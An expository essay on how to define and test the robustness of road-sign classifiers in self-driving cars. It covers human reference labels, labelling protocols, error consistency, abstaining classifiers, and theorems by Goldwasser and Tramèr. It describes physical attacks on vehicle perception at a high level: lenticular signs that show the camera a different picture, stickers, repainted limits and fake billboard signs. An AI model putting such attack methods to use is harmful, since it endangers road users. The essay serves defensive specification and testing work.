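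Later work has not settled how much human and machine vision have in common. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, again report that such manipulations affect people's perception. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate the labels machines give adversarial images, even ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this kind of evidence. In its experiments, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance after the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and the labels on offer. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

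People may still be a workable reference for pictures on which machines disagree. Reznik and colleagues tested people on pictures where each classifier they had set out to test did no better than a coin toss. Participants had unlimited time, and the majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice at least 85 per cent of the time. None of these studies tested people on road signs.

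### A standard that cannot be wrong

If c(x) is by definition what a person reads, then people never misread anything, whatever their results on GTSRB, and no attack on a person can succeed. Elsayed and colleagues reject the definition for this reason. They compare classification to deciding whether a number is prime, which has a correct answer that people in a hurry will often miss. A machine should give that answer even when people don't.

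One can reply that a reference is useful even if it can't be wrong, because a security property for f only needs a fixed label to compare f with. One can also separate the reference from the individual's judgement. If an unhurried panel sets c, the panel can't be wrong, but a driver who glances at the sign for half a second can still misread it, and so can an attacker's victim. The drawback is that if a sign fools the panel, anyone fooled in the same way counts as having read it correctly.

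Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, a conference talk, compares image recognition with older cases of deception. He pairs each judgement with the reality that it should match:

| Domain | Judgement | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| The Trojan War | The Trojans decide that the wooden horse is a gift | The horse contains an invading army |
| Malicious software | A detector labels a file harmless | The file attacks the victim's computer when it runs |
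| Image classification | A network returns a label | What people perceive in the image |

In the first two rows, everyone involved can misperceive the situation. If the Trojans' perception had set the standard, "gift" would have been the correct label for the horse. Software's behaviour can also be checked automatically. Evans describes a program that altered malicious PDF files at random and opened each version in a vulnerable reader on a virtual machine to see whether the attack still worked. The program could test thousands of versions this way without human judgement.

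A photograph of a cat can't be run to see what it does, as a PDF file can, so human perception is a reasonable standard for classifying it. The right standard for road signs is less clear. People perceive signs too, but a road authority also put them up to control traffic, and a car that fails to stop at a junction may hit someone even if every witness misread the sign.

### When the driver and the camera see different signs

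Under the oracle definition, the person and the machine see the same picture x. *DARTS* (2018) describes an attack that breaks this assumption with lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards whose picture changes as you tilt them. The driver's eyes and the car's camera are at different heights, so they view a sign from slightly different angles. The attacker can therefore print a sign that shows one picture to the driver and another to the camera. To choose the angles, the attacker needs only the heights of the driver's eyes, the camera and the sign.

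The researchers put three such signs on an indoor surface and photographed them. Their recognition system labelled every photograph correctly for the camera's angle, with high confidence. This proof of concept does not show how well the trick would work on a moving car, whose angle to the sign changes as it approaches.

The classifier makes no mistake here. *DARTS* emphasises that a person who looked at the camera's picture would agree with the classifier's label. The naive property holds if *sign* means the patch of pixels, but it fails if *sign* means the metal plate at the roadside, because the car detects something different on the plate from what the driver sees.

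One solution is to define c by how people classify the camera's picture. This is fair to f and easy to test, but the property no longer guarantees that the car's reading of a sign matches its driver's. If we instead define c by what the driver sees from the seat, no classifier can satisfy the property, because a printed "80" could give the camera exactly the same patch as a genuine one, and f must give both the same answer. A second camera at the driver's eye level would help, but adding one changes the car rather than the classifier.

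### Three candidates for the truth

"What the sign says" could mean what a person sees, what the road authority posted, or what the law requires at this place and time. For an undamaged stop sign at an ordinary junction, all three are the same, so benchmark designers can ignore the difference. The table compares these meanings in four other cases. Traffic law varies between countries, so the last column gives only the most likely answer.

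| Case | What a person sees | What the authority posted | What the law requires here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign printed on a T-shirt | "Stop" in the cropped patch; a T-shirt in the full scene | Nothing | No stop |
| Stop sign pictured on a billboard | "Stop" in the cropped patch; an advertisement in the full scene | Nothing | No stop |
| "30" convincingly repainted as "80" | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Genuine "30" with a plate limiting it to night hours, at noon | 30, with a plate | 30 at night | The ordinary limit for the road |

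The T-shirt example shows that "what a person sees" is ambiguous. A person shown only the patch, which is all f receives, will say "stop". The same person behind the wheel would see a pedestrian in a T-shirt and drive on. Both answers are correct, because the patch and the driver's view contain different information.

A billboard is harder because it stands still beside the road and can show a stop sign at full size in the official colours. Its patch might be identical to that of a real stop sign, in which case f would give both the same label. If c is what the authority posted, that label would be wrong for one of them, and another part of the car would have to detect the billboard around the sign.

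Repainting the sign changes only the person's reading, although a court might excuse a driver who believed the new number. The last two columns differ for the sign with the night-time plate, because the authority did post a 30 but it doesn't apply at noon. A tight crop like those in GTSRB would probably cut off the plate, so f's input wouldn't show that the 30 applies only at night.

Each candidate for c leads to a different promise. If c is what a person sees, the manufacturer promises that the car will read each picture as an attentive person would. The manufacturer can test this by showing pictures to people. The promise covers stickers, shadows and tinted rims that leave the number legible, but not alterations that also deceive people. Driving at 80 past the repainted sign is therefore consistent with the promise. The manufacturer can truthfully say that a careful human would have done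 the same, but that doesn't make the street any safer.

If a car must report the sign that the authority posted, it also has to resist repainted signs. A camera alone can't do this, because a good enough forgery looks exactly like a genuine 80 sign. The car would also need a trustworthy record of the signs on each road, such as a map from the authority. An attacker could then try to corrupt the map, and the map might not include a temporary limit that roadworkers put up that morning.

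The legal standard is probably closest to what a passenger wants, because it means the car always identifies the rule that applies. But that rule can depend on the hour, the type of vehicle and a police officer's hand signals. The label from f is only one piece of evidence about the rule, so the car as a whole has to provide this guarantee.

Only the first candidate can make c a function of the picture that f receives, and it does so only if people see that same picture. A security property for the classifier alone should therefore use this candidate. The property must also specify who the people are, how long they may look, and which label counts as correct when they disagree.

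## Measuring disagreement between people and machines

To test whether a classifier reads stickered signs as people do, someone has to show such signs to people and turn their answers into a reference label c(x). The result depends on how the tester asks. A labelling protocol has to fix at least six things:

- Who judges. Licensed drivers may know signs that other people don't, and a panel that excludes careless members will make fewer mistakes than the public.
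- How long they may look. Hurried viewers are easier to fool.
- The resolution. Small pictures are easier to misread.
- The context. People may see only the cropped patch or the full scene.
- The permitted answers. Someone who must choose between "30" and "80" will pick one even if the number is illegible, unless the list includes "can't tell".
- How the votes combine when people disagree.

### Three labels for a half-covered sign

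Suppose snow covers nearly half of a speed-limit sign, including the left side of the first digit, where a 3 differs from an 8. Ten people look at it. Seven answer 30, perhaps because they expect that limit in a town. Two answer 80, and one can't tell.

| Voting rule | Reference label | If the classifier answers 30 | If the classifier answers 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | None | Not covered | Not covered |
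| Majority | 30 | Correct | Wrong |
| Full distribution | 70% "30", 20% "80", 10% "can't tell" | Agrees with seven people | Agrees with two people |

Majority voting counts an answer of 80 as wrong whether seven people out of ten or all ten agreed on a different answer. The full distribution of votes records the disagreement, but somebody has to decide how much agreement is enough. Requiring unanimity is the most cautious rule, because the classifier is never penalised over a sign that people dispute. The organisers of a 2018 contest on telling birds from bicycles chose this rule.

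Requiring unanimity also makes the guarantee depend on the size of the panel, so a manufacturer could narrow its guarantee by hiring more judges. If each judge clicks the wrong button on 1 per cent of clear signs, a panel of five leaves about 5 per cent of those signs without a label, and a panel of twenty leaves about 18 per cent.

### How often five annotators agree

The choice of voting rule matters most for pictures that an attacker makes from scratch, because no benchmark supplies labels for them. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a network to generate new digits and faces, then searched its output for pictures that a classifier got wrong. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each chose a label for every picture or clicked "N/A", and the majority vote set the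 reference label. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority vote matched the dataset's label 99.6 per cent of the time.

Song and colleagues tested the attack on two digit classifiers that came with proofs of resistance to small changes. By this rule, it succeeded with 86.6 per cent of the pictures made to fool one classifier and 88.8 per cent of those made to fool the other, meaning that the majority saw the intended digit and the classifier gave a different one. The researchers point out that the proofs remain valid, because these pictures are not small changes to existing pictures.

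All five workers agreed much less often. Song and colleagues report unanimity on "more than 40%-50%" of the pictures, depending on the dataset, and on around 55 per cent of the faces, which workers sorted into female and male. Requiring unanimity would have left about half the pictures without a reference label, and the attack could not have reached the success rates of 84 per cent or more that the paper reports on every dataset.

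If all pictures were equally hard and each worker independently gave the usual label 87 per cent of the time, five workers would be unanimous on only half the pictures, so this result doesn't mean that half were unreadable. Still, the raters in Tramèr's study were almost always unanimous on unaltered digits, so the generated pictures were probably harder to read than ordinary ones.

### The range of change that people tolerate

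In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned the human standard into requirements that a program can check. Their principle is that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the machine's. To apply it, they had to find out how much an image can change before people's decisions are affected.

The visual change Δ_v is 1 − VIF, where Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) is an existing formula that estimates how much of the visible information in a picture survives an alteration. Δ_v runs from 0 for an intact picture to 1 for one that has lost all its visible information. It is also 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. The settings of image-editing software could not measure visual change, because the same increase in brightness makes a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to see.

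The experiment covered eight alterations that could plausibly cause an accident: frost, defocus blur, random noise, JPEG compression, colour jitter, and changes to brightness, contrast and RGB values. For each, the researchers altered 1,000 photographs by random amounts. About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". Five people judged each picture, altered or original, which produced 80,000 answers. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

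Hu and colleagues then sorted the pictures by Δ_v and used a statistical test to find where people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. That point is the threshold t_c. A second threshold, t_p, marks where people's answers start to differ significantly from the answers they gave to the originals. The two thresholds lead to two requirements. For a classifier f, correctness-preservation is

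$$\Pr\big[f(x')=c(x)\ \big|\ \Delta_v(x,x')\le t_c\big]\ \ge\ \Pr\big[f(x)=c(x)\big]$$

The classifier must be at least as accurate on tolerably altered pictures as on the originals. Prediction-preservation is

$$\Pr\big[f(x')=f(x)\ \big|\ \Delta_v(x,x')\le t_p\big]\ \ge\ \Pr\big[f(x')=f(x)\ \big|\ \Delta_v(x,x')\le \epsilon\big]$$

Here ε is small enough to include only the least altered pictures, so the classifier must keep its answers as consistently under tolerable changes as under almost invisible ones. The first requirement uses the original picture's correct label, as the corrupted-instance definition does, while the second matches the prediction-change definition and needs no labels. Both requirements concern the average over alterations rather than every alteration.

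The thresholds for four of the alterations depend heavily on which pictures are used. ImageNet photographs are fairly sharp, while those in CIFAR-10 are only 32 pixels wide.

| Alteration | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
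| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

People tolerated less frost and compression on the small pictures, as expected. For contrast, oddly, people's answers started to change at 0.28 on sharp photographs but only at 0.86 on blurry ones. Some of these thresholds may be rough estimates. A drop in people's accuracy would also be harder to detect in a smaller experiment, so the method would tend to give a wider "tolerated" range and a stricter requirement for the machine.

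Hu and colleagues tested 13 classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The largest loss of accuracy, from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent, was for a CIFAR-10 network under changes of contrast. On ImageNet the losses were about half a percentage point or less, and several networks slightly exceeded the target for prediction-preservation.

Every classifier failed, partly because of how the test works. ResNet-50, a standard network, was 99.53 per cent accurate on the original pictures and 99.08 per cent accurate on noisy versions. To pass with 95 per cent confidence at the reported margin of error, it would have had to be one percentage point more accurate on the noisy pictures than on the originals, which would put it above 100 per cent. The size of each classifier's loss in accuracy is therefore more informative than whether it passed.

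The numbers for road signs would have to come from new experiments. People could still tell whether a picture contained a car when defocus blur had raised Δ_v to 0.98, but they would probably stop being able to tell "30" from "80" at a much lower Δ_v. VIF also cannot handle rotation or other geometric changes, and a sticker that hides one stroke of a digit can leave most of the visual information intact.

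Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, with 16 categories of object, 14 kinds of image corruption and 7,718 participants. They report that no network matched people over the whole range from intact to unrecognisable images. Different types of random noise had much the same effect on people but different effects on networks, so a tester can't assume that a network able to cope with one type will cope with another. Shen and colleagues limit their claim to average performance and leave the worst case to research on attacks.

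### Error consistency

A person and a machine can have the same accuracy and still make their mistakes on different signs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It counts the pictures on which the two are both right or both wrong, then corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is

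$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

A κ of 1 means the person and the machine fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means their failures overlap as much as chance would predict. Suppose a person and a machine each read 95 per cent of 1,000 signs correctly. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If they are both right or both wrong on 930 signs, κ = (0.93 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.26.

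In this example, the person and the machine each misread 50 signs, including 15 that both misread. Chance alone would produce two or three shared mistakes. The machine also misread 35 signs that the person read correctly, and these errors matter most for the naive property. Two machines with the same κ could differ greatly in how dangerous these errors are, since κ gives the same weight to confusing two speed limits as to missing a stop sign. It also counts as agreement any sign that both misread, even if their wrong answers differ.

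Geirhos and colleagues compared people with networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ between two people was 0.331, but between ResNet-50 and a person it was 0.068. ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the brain had a κ of 0.711.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) makes κ more intuitive with a model in which the machine copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the signs and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals that fraction, so a κ of 0.26 corresponds to copying on about a quarter of the signs.

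They also show that the measure is unstable when errors are rare. In the example above, κ would be 0.16 if the two had shared 10 mistakes rather than 15, and 0.37 if they had shared 20. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials, with pictures hard enough to keep accuracy around 75 per cent and always below 90 per cent.

On GTSRB, the usual figure for human accuracy is 98.84 per cent, and the best classifier reaches 99.71 per cent. At those accuracies, κ could not exceed about 0.40 even if the person had also made all of the machine's mistakes. A low κ on GTSRB would therefore be weak evidence that the machine processes signs differently from people.

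Error consistency also needs correct labels from a source other than the person being compared with the machine. If that person's answers define c, the person is never wrong. Klein and colleagues prove that κ is then zero, unless the machine is also never wrong, in which case κ is undefined. To use κ, a tester has to let a panel set the labels and compare the machine with individuals outside the panel.

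### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent models still differ from people in which pictures they get wrong. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of pictures unlike those in the models' training data, found values of κ between 0.15 and 0.45. Klein and colleagues recalculated the results of an earlier comparison with 52 networks and found that people agree with one another more than networks agree with people, but many of the differences between networks were too small to distinguish from noise.

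*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low scores in the 2020 study at least partly to people being much more accurate than the networks on the same pictures.

People also vary. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared 45 models with ten observers on how they group the parts of a picture. The average κ between two observers was 0.489, but pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, and the observers' accuracy ranged from 59 to 84 per cent. A machine could agree with the observers better than some of them agree with each other, so a requirement to match "a person" means little until the protocol specifies which people.

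King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, tested a case closer to the snowy speed-limit sign by laying horizontal bars across photographs of 80 objects. The bars were black, or took their colour from the object or from the scene around it. People saw a covered picture for 150 milliseconds, then an uncovered one, and judged whether both showed the same kind of object. They were right 93.0 per cent of the time when the first picture had no bars, 87.4 per cent with black bars and 85.5 per cent with scene-coloured ones. Older networks, by contrast, did worst with black bars.

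The difference between black and scene-coloured bars was small for people, though statistically significant. The networks also had a harder task because they had to choose among 1,000 labels. Even so, an engineer who has measured how much black tape people tolerate on a sign should not assume that the result holds for tape of another colour, or that people and machines will rank the colours alike.

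The human scores in this study also depend on which participants were included. King and colleagues collected data from 240 people and kept 165 for analysis, after excluding anyone who failed too many attention checks or scored below 75 per cent overall. Such exclusions are normal, but they raise the human average. The researchers also excluded colour-blind people, which makes sense in a study of colour, although many colour-blind people drive.

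### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a tester draws n stickered signs at random, shows each one to a panel, and finds that the classifier agrees with the panel every time. If the true rate of disagreement were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After testing n signs and finding no disagreement, the tester can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of disagreement is below 3/n. For 3,000 signs, the bound is 0.1 per cent. This bound is useful for ordinary driving, and the tester can calculate it without understanding how the classifier works.

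The trials must be independent, so thirty video frames of one sign do not count as thirty trials. The signs and stickers must also come from the same mix that cars will encounter. Tighter bounds require much more labelling. A bound of one in a million requires three million signs, which would take more than 8,000 hours to label with five judges per sign and two seconds per answer.

### When the attacker searches

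Random testing can miss a sticker that an attacker would find by searching. Suppose the guarantee covers a million possible stickers on each sign, and only one of them fools the classifier. A tester who checks 3,000 random combinations of sign and sticker has a 99.7 per cent chance of finding no disagreement, and correctly reports that the rate of disagreement is below 0.1 per cent. But an attacker who finds the right sticker for each sign succeeds every time, so the robust accuracy R is zero. With a copy of the model that can process 1,000 pictures a second, the attacker can try all million stickers on one sign in 17 minutes.

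Tests on real sign classifiers show a similar contrast. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on GTSRB that read 99.0 and 97.4 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. They counted an image as robust to a type of change if they found no permitted change of that type that caused a misreading. For random noise, rotation and colour changes such as brightness, at least 93.9 per cent of images were robust. When each pixel could change separately within an ℓ∞ limit, about half were robust for the less accurate network and almost none for the more accurate one.

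The changes were not matched in size, so the figures don't isolate the effect of searching. They do show that a classifier can score highly on everyday disturbances and still have almost no robustness to chosen pixel changes. Robustness was also lower when changes were combined, with 94.7 per cent of images robust to shifting and 93.0 per cent to rescaling, but only 85.5 per cent to both together. Berghoff and colleagues accept that such testing cannot provide absolute guarantees, and expect specialised attacks to lower the scores further.

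A tester can also search for pictures that change the classifier's answer, and ask people to judge only those. Song and colleagues did much the same, using a program to find candidates and people to judge them. This method saves a great deal of labelling, but it misses cases of excessive invariance, in which people's answer changes and the classifier's does not. To find those, people would also have to judge pictures on which the classifier's answer stayed the same.

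People cannot look at every altered version of a road-sign picture. If each colour value in a 32-by-32-pixel picture may move up or down by as much as 8 levels, the picture has up to 17^3072 altered versions, or about 10^3780. Eight billion people each labelling one picture a second for a century would label fewer than 10^20.

People can label more of the perturbation set when it is defined by a few physical conditions. With 41 angles and 50 levels of brightness, a sign has 2,050 versions, which a panel could label in a few hours. The tester would still have to assume that nobody's answer changes between neighbouring settings. Adding a patch of dirt that varies in horizontal position, vertical position, size and darkness, with 50 steps for each, raises the count to almost 13 billion pictures per sign.

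## Allowing the classifier to abstain

People disagree about some pictures and will never see most of the pictures an attacker could make. A manufacturer can avoid both problems by promising something weaker, provided that the classifier may abstain, which means returning "no confident answer" instead of a label. The weaker promise is that the classifier never makes a confident mistake on an unambiguous input. An input is unambiguous if a specified panel of people unanimously gives it one label. If A is the set of such inputs, c(x) is the panel's label and ⊥ stands for abstaining, the property is

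$$f(x)\in\{c(x),\ \bot\}\quad\text{for every } x\in A$$

This definition relaxes the error-region definition by letting the classifier decline to answer and by not counting its answers to disputed pictures. The snow-covered speed-limit sign that divided the ten judges is therefore outside A. Nobody has to label pictures in advance, because a panel only needs to look at a picture when somebody claims the classifier has misread it.

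The property does not require the classifier to abstain on doubtful signs, so a classifier that confidently reads the snowy sign as 80 can still satisfy it. An attacker can therefore put a sign outside the guarantee by smearing it until one judge hesitates, even if most drivers could still read it.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a public contest to test this property. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers try to make it give the wrong one of the two labels. The main rules are:

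- Defenders publish their code and the trained model, so attackers have full access.
- Attackers may submit any picture, whether or not it is an altered copy of another.
- At least three people judge each submission. All of them must say that it definitely shows one of the two objects and definitely not the other.
- The model must answer at least 80 per cent of a private set of clean pictures correctly.
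- The first model to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money. The other half goes to attackers.

Under the rule in Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a model loses if it confidently labels even one picture as a bird when the judges unanimously call it a bicycle. Brown and colleagues chose the task of telling birds from bicycles because people can reliably label any picture and ordinary networks already classify clean pictures correctly, but it would be hard to solve with hand-written rules.

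Surviving for 90 days would not prove the property, but it would be much better evidence than surviving a fixed list of attacks, because the attackers would have had the full model, a free choice of picture and a cash incentive.

The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, and expected it to attract defences that worked only against those attacks. They wrote such a defence themselves in a few lines of code. It adds random noise to the image and rounds the model's confidence to 0 or 1, which stops both of the attacks that alter individual pixels.

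The contest's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists results from the warm-up, in which each model could abstain on a fifth of the pictures. An ordinary network scored 1.6 per cent against one of the pixel attacks. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100 per cent on every test. According to a status note from April 2020, the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The page lists no launch date or winner. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, shows no changes to the project's files between September 2020 and July 2024.

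### The same rules for stop signs

In a stop-sign version of the contest, the classifier could answer "stop sign", "no stop sign" or "abstain". The table shows how the rules would treat each answer.

| Panel's verdict | "Stop sign" | "No stop sign" | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimously a stop sign | Correct | Confident mistake: a hidden sign | Allowed |
| Unanimously no stop sign | Confident mistake: a faked sign | Correct | Allowed |
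| Not unanimous | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

"No stop sign" is a far larger class than "bicycle". In the original contest, a picture that shows neither object is not a valid attack, so a model can confidently call a sheet of printed noise a bird without losing. In the new version, the panel would agree that the sheet is not a stop sign, and a model that answered "stop sign" would lose. The model has to withstand noise, advertisements and anything else an attacker can put in front of a camera.

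Requiring unanimity would still leave many fakes outside the guarantee. In the survey by Ma's group, 21 per cent of people took the logo-like posters for real signs. If each judge independently had that chance of making the same mistake, a panel of three would unanimously reject only about half of the posters. The guarantee would not cover the other half, although most people would not mistake them for signs.

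Some of the contest's rules about valid pictures would also have to change. Nothing may cover any part of the bird or bicycle, which, read strictly, would exclude every sticker attack. The object must fill at least half the picture, which suits a cropped patch but not a street scene with a stop sign 50 metres away. Paintings and toys don't count, so by analogy the guarantee would not cover a stop sign pictured on a billboard, although an attacker could easily put one up.

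The car also needs to distinguish between the classifier abstaining and the detector finding no sign. If the planner treated them the same way, the car would drive past a stop sign on which the classifier had abstained, and the table would still list the outcome as "allowed".

### Why the promise needs a coverage condition

A system that abstains on every input never makes a confident mistake. To exclude it, the manufacturer has to add a coverage condition, which sets a minimum share κ of ordinary inputs that the system must answer correctly:

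$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f(x)=c(x)]\ \ge\ \kappa$$

Brown and colleagues set κ at 80 per cent but word the condition in three ways. The first requires the model to reach 80 per cent accuracy on the clean pictures, the second allows it to abstain on at most 20 per cent of them, and the third requires "perfect accuracy on 80%" of them. A model that never abstains and misreads 200 out of 1,000 clean pictures meets the first two conditions. The third seems intended to exclude such a model by requiring a perfect score on the pictures where the model is most confident. The clean pictures must stay private because a model could otherwise memorise them and abstain on everything else.

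A car would need a much higher κ, because at 80 per cent, a car that passes 50 signs a day could fail to read ten of them. The classifier would also need a separate minimum for each label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test pictures show stop signs. A system that correctly answers "no stop sign" for the other 900 and abstains on all 100 stop signs has a coverage of 90 per cent and makes no confident mistakes, but it never recognises a stop sign.

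### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner allowed to abstain can keep mistakes rare even when the attacker can present any input. The setting resembles a game, as does the 1984 definition of secure encryption that Goldwasser co-invented.

1. The learner receives n ordinary pictures with their correct labels, drawn at random from a distribution P, and trains a classifier h.
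2. Chance supplies n fresh pictures from P. The adversary, who knows h and everything else about the learner, replaces as many of them as he likes with anything he likes.
3. The learner receives the resulting batch without labels and decides which of its pictures h should answer. It abstains on the rest.

The theorem bounds two rates. The error rate is the share of the adversary's batch that h answers wrongly. The rejection rate is the share of the fresh pictures, as they were before the adversary touched them, on which the learner's rule would abstain. With probability at least 1 − δ, both rates are at most

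$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

whatever the adversary puts in the batch. The number d is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers that the learner considers. It measures how flexible the class is, and equals the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination.

The learner's procedure, Rejectron, searches for a rival classifier that agrees with h on every training picture but disagrees with it on more than a share ε* of the batch. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then searches again among the remaining pictures, until it finds no more rivals. The correct labelling is a possible rival, because h makes no mistakes on the training pictures. If h were still answering more than ε* of the batch wrongly, the search would have found a rival and continued. Rejectron seldom rejects ordinary pictures, because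 it never rejects a training picture and new ordinary pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures.

The learner has to see the whole batch because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they found an example that a classifier misread and added 3,000 almost identical copies to the test batch. SelectiveNet, an existing abstaining classifier that judges each picture on its own, misread the copies. A simplified version of the new method trained a second program to distinguish the test batch from the training pictures, and abstained on pictures that looked new. It made few errors, and most of the pictures it rejected were copies.

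#### What a car would need

The theorem assumes that each picture has one correct label, which stays the same between training and use, and that some classifier in the chosen class gets every label right. If even the best classifier in that class mislabels a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee that both rates stay below √(η/8), which is about 3.5 per cent when η is 1 per cent.

The car would also need a large batch. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that to keep the two rates near ε, both the training set and the batch must contain on the order of d/ε² pictures. A car can't wait for that many at a junction, but a manufacturer could run the procedure overnight on pictures from a whole fleet, much as they suggest running an offensive-image filter once a day. This might expose a cluster of strange stop signs, but only after cars had driven past them.

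For a simple class with d = 10, 100,000 labelled pictures give an ε* of about 6 per cent. When d is one million, which is low for a modern neural network, an ε* of 5 per cent requires about 29 billion labelled pictures and a batch of the same size. The formula is only an upper bound, so a real system might do much better, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

The guarantee is also weaker than the contest's "never". An ε* of 1 per cent allows 100 misread signs in a batch of 10,000, and all 100 could be at the junction the attacker chose. The follow-up *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) gives a method that labels the whole batch without abstaining, but its guarantee again depends on a perturbation set.

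### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

Abstaining helps less when the classifier must judge each sign alone and the attacker makes limited changes. Tramèr (2021) considers a classifier g that may abstain in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. The classifier g is robust on a sign x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, gives the same label or abstains. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a g can build a classifier that always answers and is robust on the same signs at distance ε/2.

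Suppose an attacker has changed x into x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g gives a label, return it.
2. If g abstains, search the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g does label, and return that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and g labels it. Any other picture that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so g's label for it must also be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

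Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 without abstaining can be turned into an abstaining one that is robust at ε. Allowing a classifier to abstain therefore doubles the size of the changes it can withstand, but cannot increase it further if computing time is unlimited.

In practice, nobody has enough computing time to search every picture within ε/2 of x̂. Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to check whether published claims are plausible. He argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. He examined 14 published methods for detecting attacked pictures, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The claim for one method was 75 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies 75 per cent at 1.45 without abstaining. The best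 classifier known reached 30 per cent at that distance.

Most of these methods had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Results for methods that come with proofs closely match the theorem. One classifier that cannot abstain had a proven accuracy of 39 per cent at a perturbation size of 4/255, while one that can abstain had 37 per cent at 8/255.

Tramèr notes that the theorem does not cover patches. The theorem needs a distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε, and two small patches in different places do not combine into one slightly larger patch. The theorem does apply if the distance is the number of changed pixels, wherever they are. In that case, if a classifier can withstand any change to a tenth of the pixels by abstaining, there is also one that can withstand any change to a twentieth without abstaining. Abstaining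 might help more against a single sticker of limited area.

### Detection and mitigation

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare two ways of responding to a suspicious input. The defender trains a classifier f and shows it to an attacker, who sends back one or more inputs. With detection, the defender either flags the inputs or keeps f's answers. With mitigation, the defender may also replace f's answers with better ones. Both parties have limited computing power. The defender must rarely flag natural inputs, and the answers left unflagged must nearly always be correct.

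For classification, a detection method exists exactly when a mitigation method does. A detection method becomes a mitigation method if the defender returns f's answer along with the flag. Conversely, the defender can turn a mitigation method into a detection method by raising a flag whenever its answer differs from f's. If f returns "yield" and the mitigation method returns "stop", at least one is wrong, because a sign has only one correct label.

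This conversion requires no infeasible search and no limit on how the attacker may alter the input, so it avoids both restrictions of Tramèr's theorem. But it only turns one defence into another. It does not show that either exists for road signs.

The equivalence fails when an input has many acceptable outputs, because two good answers may differ. Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task of this type for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. A driving model that describes its next manoeuvre in words might have the same problem, since it can phrase a correct instruction in many ways.

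### When the attacker wants an abstention

Under all these definitions, an attack fails if the system abstains on the altered input. But an attacker who wants to stop traffic would consider that a success. Suppose a sticker makes the classifier abstain on a stop sign. The classifier has met the definition, but the car still has to either brake or drive on. If it brakes whenever the classifier abstains, a sticker on a sign beside a fast road can slow every car that passes. If it drives on, the attacker has in effect hidden the sign.

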